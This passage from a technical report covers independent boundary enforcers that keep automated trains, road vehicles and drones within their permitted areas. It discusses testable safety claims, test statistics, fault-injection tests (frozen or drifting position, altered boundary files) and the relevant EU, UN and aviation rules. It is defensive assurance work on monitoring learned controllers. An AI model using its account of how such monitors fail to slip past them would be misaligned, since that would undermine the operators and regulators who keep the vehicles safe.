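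At startup, before the train had passed a balise, the positioning software could also choose a starting balise from a digital map. It calculated distances from geographical coordinates, presumably supplied by a satellite receiver, and used the result until the train reached the next balise. This worked on all the test days with dynamic GoA4 running. If the perception system or the positioning failed, the train applied full service braking and waited. But the team deliberately tested only what it called the "happy flow", without infrastructure faults, train failures or emergencies, so the trial provides little evidence about how well an enforcer restrains faulty automation.

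The German AutomatedTrain project chose conditions much closer to those in D8.3. Its design uses ETCS Level 2 in Full Supervision at up to 40 km/h, without passengers or level crossings. The team could leave out collisions with other trains because ETCS already protects against them. It planned no safety functions based on machine learning, and the train reacts to every object on the track in the same way. An obstacle can trigger the emergency brake through the vehicle control system rather than through ETCS. After an automatic stop, a person in the control centre decides what happens next.

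Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that the project has since demonstrated the system on an open network. A Siemens Mireo train prepared itself, ran its self-tests and travelled without a driver from the depot to its starting station, reacting to obstacles on the way. This is good evidence that the parts can work together under ETCS, but the article doesn't show how reliably they work together because it omits the number of runs and failures.

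Gurnik and colleagues planned a harder test for early 2026 on a 20-kilometre regional line in Czechia. The line has ETCS Level 2 and several unprotected level crossings, which the German project had excluded. The planned tests included obstacles, remote driving and modules from different suppliers, and all traction and braking commands were to stay within the ETCS limits.

### What a road or drone operator lacks

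Rails simplify the enforcer's task more than anything in its software does. A train's position is a single distance along a known route, and its boundary is a point on that route. The automation can't steer around the limit, and the interlocking controls the track switches. By contrast, a road vehicle can leave its area anywhere along the edge, and a drone can also leave upwards.

The railway also gives a train permission to move only after the interlocking has checked for other trains and locked the route. A city doesn't reserve a street for a shuttle in this way. The same system makes stopping safer, because the movement authority of the train behind ends before it reaches the stopped train. Nothing similar protects a shuttle that brakes in its lane or a drone that has to land.

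Each part of the reference also has someone responsible for it. An infrastructure manager maintains the balises, gradients and radio network, and trains and track follow common specifications. The European Commission's 2026 amendment to the signalling rules provides for new procedures to test current ETCS and automatic train operation equipment. A road operator usually has to arrange maintenance separately, as with road tags, and devise its own tests.

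A closed site can reproduce some of these conditions. In a mine or container yard, the owner can install tags, keep other traffic out and grant each vehicle one section at a time. Vehicles that can steer would still need protection along the sides of each section.

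## Testing and judging the safety claim

The railway analysis sets a tolerable failure rate for each function, so an assessor has a definite claim to check. The developer of an enforcer for a road vehicle or drone usually has to write such a claim before anyone can test it.

### Writing a claim that can fail

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle declares that its driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks, compared with manual driving in similar services. A vehicle could meet this standard and still leave its permitted area every week, as long as it drove safely on the wrong streets. The enforcer therefore needs a narrower claim. With the figures from the independence example, it could read:

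*While driving itself, the vehicle crosses the approved boundary less than once in a million hours.*

The developer should then state the assumptions behind the claim, with numbers. In this invented example, they are:

- The learned controller makes no more than 0.01 demands an hour.
- The position error exceeds its bound, without an alarm within six seconds, on no more than 3 demands in 100,000.
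- The stored boundary is nowhere more than 0.5 metres outside the approved line.
- The brakes reach 5 m/s² within half a second on every surface the ODD allows.
- No more than 1 demand in 100,000 has a cause that also disables the enforcer.

The target allows the enforcer to fail on 10 demands in 100,000. The reference and the shared causes account for 4 of these, which leaves 6 for all other faults, such as those in the enforcer's own hardware and software.

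Assumptions can also make a claim impossible to refute. If the operator may exclude an exit from the count by blaming the satellites, no number of exits will count against the enforcer. Every exit should therefore count, whatever its cause. If satellite faults turn out to be more common than the developer assumed, the operator can no longer rely on the claim.

Somebody also has to detect when the vehicle leaves the ODD. The European Commission requires the driving system to log events such as collisions, emergency stops and lane changes, but its list of events to log on board omits leaving the ODD. The log may therefore not show an exit that both the controller and the enforcer miss. To catch such exits, the operator can fit a separate recorder with its own receiver and compare the recorded positions with the approved line after each shift. Roadside cameras at a few gates would add a check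 that doesn't depend on satellites.

### What 30,000 demands can prove

If the enforcer fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n demands is:

chance of no failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure probability is one in 10,000 per demand, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 per cent after 29,956 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure therefore support a failure probability below one in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the failure probability gives the approximate number of failure-free demands needed for this level of confidence.

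At a 95 per cent confidence level, an enforcer that only just misses the target would still pass about one test in 20, so a company that tried 20 such designs could expect one of them to pass. The confidence level does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true.

The test is also hard on good designs.

| True failure probability | Chance of passing 30,000 demands without a failure |
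|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

An enforcer with a third of the target failure rate would still fail the test more often than it passed. The developer can allow for this by choosing a longer test in advance, for example one that permits a single failure in about 47,400 demands. Extending the test only after a failure would make it easier to pass than its stated confidence implies. If the team changes the enforcer after a failure, it should restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different design.

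On a closed track with one demand every two minutes, 30,000 demands take 1,000 hours. That is practical with several vehicles, unlike the 3 million hours needed in normal service.

The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose the team makes 100 runs a day for 300 days and, in the extreme case, the day's satellite conditions make all of that day's runs succeed or fail together. The team then has only 300 independent results, which support a failure probability below about 1 per cent. Testing at the same hour each day makes the results even less independent, because the GPS satellites return to nearly the same places in the sky about four minutes earlier each day.

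The test demands also have to resemble those in service. For example, an enforcer might fail once in 100,000 demands on dry roads but once in 500 on snow. If 5 per cent of the demands in service occur on snow, it fails about once in 9,100 demands overall and misses the target. It would still pass a test on dry roads alone about three times out of four. The learned controller may also make most of its mistakes on snow, so the developer should estimate the mix from the controller's recorded errors instead of from weather statistics.

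### Why rarer failures need other evidence

Testing becomes impractical for the rarest failures. The EGNOS integrity figure is 2 in 10 million per approach. Supporting it at 95 per cent confidence would take 15 million periods of 150 seconds without an unannounced failure, or about 71 years of continuous reception. Running 71 receivers for a year would not be equivalent, because one satellite fault can affect all of them.

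Analysis can combine evidence about how often satellites fail, how often a receiver misses such a failure and how often the vehicle is near the boundary. If these figures are independent, the developer can multiply them to estimate how often an undetected failure occurs near the boundary. Formal proof can cover every case of a well-defined calculation, as it did for parts of NASA's Safeguard. A proof might establish that the enforcer always sends its brake command early enough, for any polygon and any permitted speed, as long as the position error stays within its bound and the brakes work as specified. Measurements still have to support those two conditions.

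Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose during a test. It shows how the enforcer responds to the fault but not how often the fault occurs, so the developer needs both figures:

contribution to failures = share of demands with the fault × chance that the enforcer then fails

Suppose position drift occurs in one of every 1,000 demands. If the team injects 300 drifts and the enforcer stops the vehicle inside the boundary each time, its failure probability during a drift is below about 1 per cent. Drifts then cause fewer than one failure per 100,000 demands. Showing this with ordinary demands would have taken about 300,000 runs. However, this limit depends on the estimate of one in 1,000, and if drifts are ten times as common, the limit is ten times as high.

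### Five faults to inject

The examples in the table use a speed of 15 metres a second.

| Fault | How to inject it | Response to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen position | Repeat the last fix with new timestamps while the vehicle moves | The enforcer carries the position forward with the wheel count, or brakes within a third of a second if it has 5 metres to spare |
| Slow drift | Move the reported position inward by 10 centimetres a second | The enforcer stops the vehicle within 50 seconds, before the drift exceeds a 5-metre error bound |
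| Wrong boundary file | Change one digit, load last year's file, then move the line in an otherwise valid file | The enforcer rejects the first two, and a reviewer finds the third before release |
| Late message | Delay each fix by one second, first with its true timestamp and then with a new one | The enforcer adds the 15 metres travelled since the fix, or brakes |
| Lost power | Cut the enforcer's supply at full speed, then lower the voltage slowly | The brakes come on without a command |

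A late message with a new timestamp is easy to miss at a steady speed because the reported position lags by a constant distance. The error becomes visible when the vehicle stops and its reported position keeps moving for another second, so the test should include changes of speed.

Moving a boundary line in the reference file tests people more than equipment, so the team should put a file with this change through the normal release process without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer approves it, better enforcer software won't solve the problem.

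The team should introduce most faults while the vehicle is heading for the boundary. Freezing the reported position in the middle of a large district tests the alarm but does not show whether the vehicle would have stopped before the boundary. For some runs, the team should also feed simulated satellite signals into the antenna cable, because altering the coordinates in software does not test the receiver.

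A fixed list of faults covers only those that somebody thought of. The team can use a simulator to automatically vary the size, timing and combination of faults and search for the cases with the smallest safety margin. They can then repeat the worst cases on the track. The team should also include runs without faults to measure unnecessary stops.

European law now requires some fault injection for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lists tests in which someone interrupts the wireless link, disconnects a sensor, creates a critical fault in the car park's equipment or disables a vehicle system. The manufacturer selects the tests relevant to its system, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can request additional scenarios. The listed tests mostly cover missing signals and broken parts, and none specifically covers a slow drift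 or a misplaced boundary. An authority that wants to test the enforcer described here would have to request those scenarios.

### What road law requires at the edge of the ODD

Three sets of rules matter most in Europe, and none of them appears to require an independent reference.

UN Regulation 157, which is in force, covers automated lane keeping with a driver available to take over. The lane-keeping system itself must detect when it has to return control, prompt the driver to take over, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It therefore still determines when it has reached its own limits.

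EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. It is in force, and its latest amendment took effect in March 2026. The driving system must recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), detect when an ODD condition, including any permitted area, no longer holds, and anticipate exits. When the system reaches a boundary, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop and warn any operator.

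The regulation defines the driving system as all the hardware and software that together perform the driving task. A manufacturer could therefore probably use an enforcer to meet the duty for the permitted area, but it could also leave the whole duty to the learned controller. The application must describe the maps, the positioning equipment and the connections between components, so an assessor can start there when checking whether the enforcer and the learned controller are separate.

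The European Commission's stopping rules also affect the margin, because they say a safe stop should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. At that rate, braking from 15 metres a second takes 28.1 metres rather than the 22.5 calculated earlier, which increases the margin from 35.5 to 41.1 metres. To keep the shorter margin, a developer has to argue that every enforcer stop follows a severe failure. That may be true when the controller ignores the boundary, but it is less convincing when the enforcer stops a working vehicle because the satellite signal has faded.

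After a stop, the vehicle may move again once the driving system's own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. For a boundary stop, this is weaker than a brake that only a person can release, because if the controller's position estimate is wrong, its checks may also wrongly confirm that the cause is gone.

The 2026 amendment goes further for automated parking. If the system relies on outside information, the manufacturer must ensure that this information is available and secure, and the car must refuse to start when the information is unsuitable. But a car that only appeared to leave the ODD because of a temporary positioning error may continue its trip once something confirms that it is still inside. The amendment does not specify what should provide this confirmation. If the car's cameras provide it, learned perception can cancel an outside warning. At the 30 km/h speed limit,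 the car travels 8.3 metres for every second the confirmation takes.

**The UN regulation on automated driving systems** is not yet in force. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle rules, approved it in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on July 30. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, Canada and China backed the same rules under a separate agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

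The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The wording of the manufacturer's safety claim therefore matters more. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says manufacturers must describe the ODD, including its geographic limits. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security vendor AUTOCRYPT, says that if a system relies on a person to take over and nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself into a lower-risk state.

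An independent reference could fit into the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal under which manufacturers would describe how the system responds to failures, which could include using redundant and diverse systems. That would allow a separate satellite receiver or tag reader but not require one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that experts were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules in 2026. The guidance would be a good place to ask manufacturers what still detects an ODD exit when the vehicle's own position estimate is wrong.

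### How much credit aviation gives an external monitor

EASA has more detailed guidance on learned components, but the part most relevant to an unattended aircraft is still a draft. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. According to EASA (2026), a proposed new issue, published on June 3, 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user may not be present. EASA's separate package of detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, is also only a proposal.

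EASA's general principle is that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the learned system. This favours an enforcer, because the operator relies less on the learned controller to keep the drone inside its area if a separate device does so. But EASA's summary does not specify how much less evidence the controller would then need.

It comes closest to giving explicit credit in a rule for software tools that aviation organisations use. A learned tool may not need qualification, the formal approval of a tool for safety work, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An enforcer checks only whether the drone is about to cross a boundary, so a controller that flew the drone into a crane well inside the area would pass every check. The developer can therefore ask for credit only on containment, and needs separate evidence for everything else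 the controller does.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that existing standards, including DO-178 for aircraft software and DO-200B for aeronautical data, are insufficient for developing learned systems. This is a good reason to keep learned parts out of the enforcer, so that its developer can use established standards while methods for the controller are still under discussion.

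### Changes that reopen the approval

The evidence applies to a particular controller, enforcer, reference and boundary, and a change to any of them can invalidate part of it.

| Change | What it may invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the controller | The demand rate and the mix of demands | Simulated routes with the enforcer only recording, then track runs for any new kind of approach |
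| New receiver or antenna position | The error bound, the reaction time and the distance to the bumper | Measurements on the route, signal faults and stopping tests |
| Changed signal service | The integrity risk, the time to alert and the coverage | A comparison of the new service terms with every assumption, then the margin calculation |
| Edited boundary | The data error, the steepest approach and the reception near the line | An independent comparison with the approval, and test stops at new edges |

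The European Commission requires manufacturers to identify the approved software version, and the vehicle's log must show which version was running at each recorded event. An assessor can use the log to compare stops before and after retraining. But a signal provider can change its service and make the evidence out of date without any change to the vehicle's software version, so the operator needs to follow the provider's notices and name someone who decides whether a change affects the claim.

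A full review of every boundary edit would be too slow for emergencies, since California gives fleets two minutes to respond to an emergency closure. The developer can get approval in advance for edits that only remove area, and require a full review for any edit that adds area. But if a removal leaves a vehicle outside the permitted area, a simple enforcer will stop it in the middle of the emergency. The procedure should therefore give vehicles already in the closed zone a limited time and a fixed route to leave.

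Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each raise the demand rate by 10 per cent would multiply it by about 2.6, even if each looked harmless compared with the previous version. The developer should compare every new version with the limits in the claim, not only with the version before it.

### Evidence that would refute the claim

The developer and the assessor should agree on this list before the vehicle enters service. The figures refer to the example claim of one exit in a million hours.

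- **Too many exits.** If the true rate were one in a million hours, four or more exits in the first million hours would have a probability of about 2 per cent. A single exit in the first 10,000 hours would have a probability of about 1 per cent.
- **Too many demands.** Service records or simulations show that the controller makes clearly more than 0.01 demands an hour.
- **A reference that is wrong too often.** Comparison with surveyed points shows that errors exceed the bound without an alarm more often than the claim assumes.
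- **A misplaced line.** The stored boundary lies more than 0.5 metres outside the approved one at any point.
- **A long stop.** On a surface that the ODD allows, the vehicle needs more room to stop than the margin provides.
- **A missed fault.** An injected fault that the developer claimed to cover takes the vehicle over the line.
- **A shared cause.** An inspection or incident reveals one event that disables both the controller and the enforcer, and the claim did not allow for it.
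- **An unprotected trip.** The records show that a vehicle drove itself with the enforcer switched off, disconnected or loaded with an unapproved boundary.
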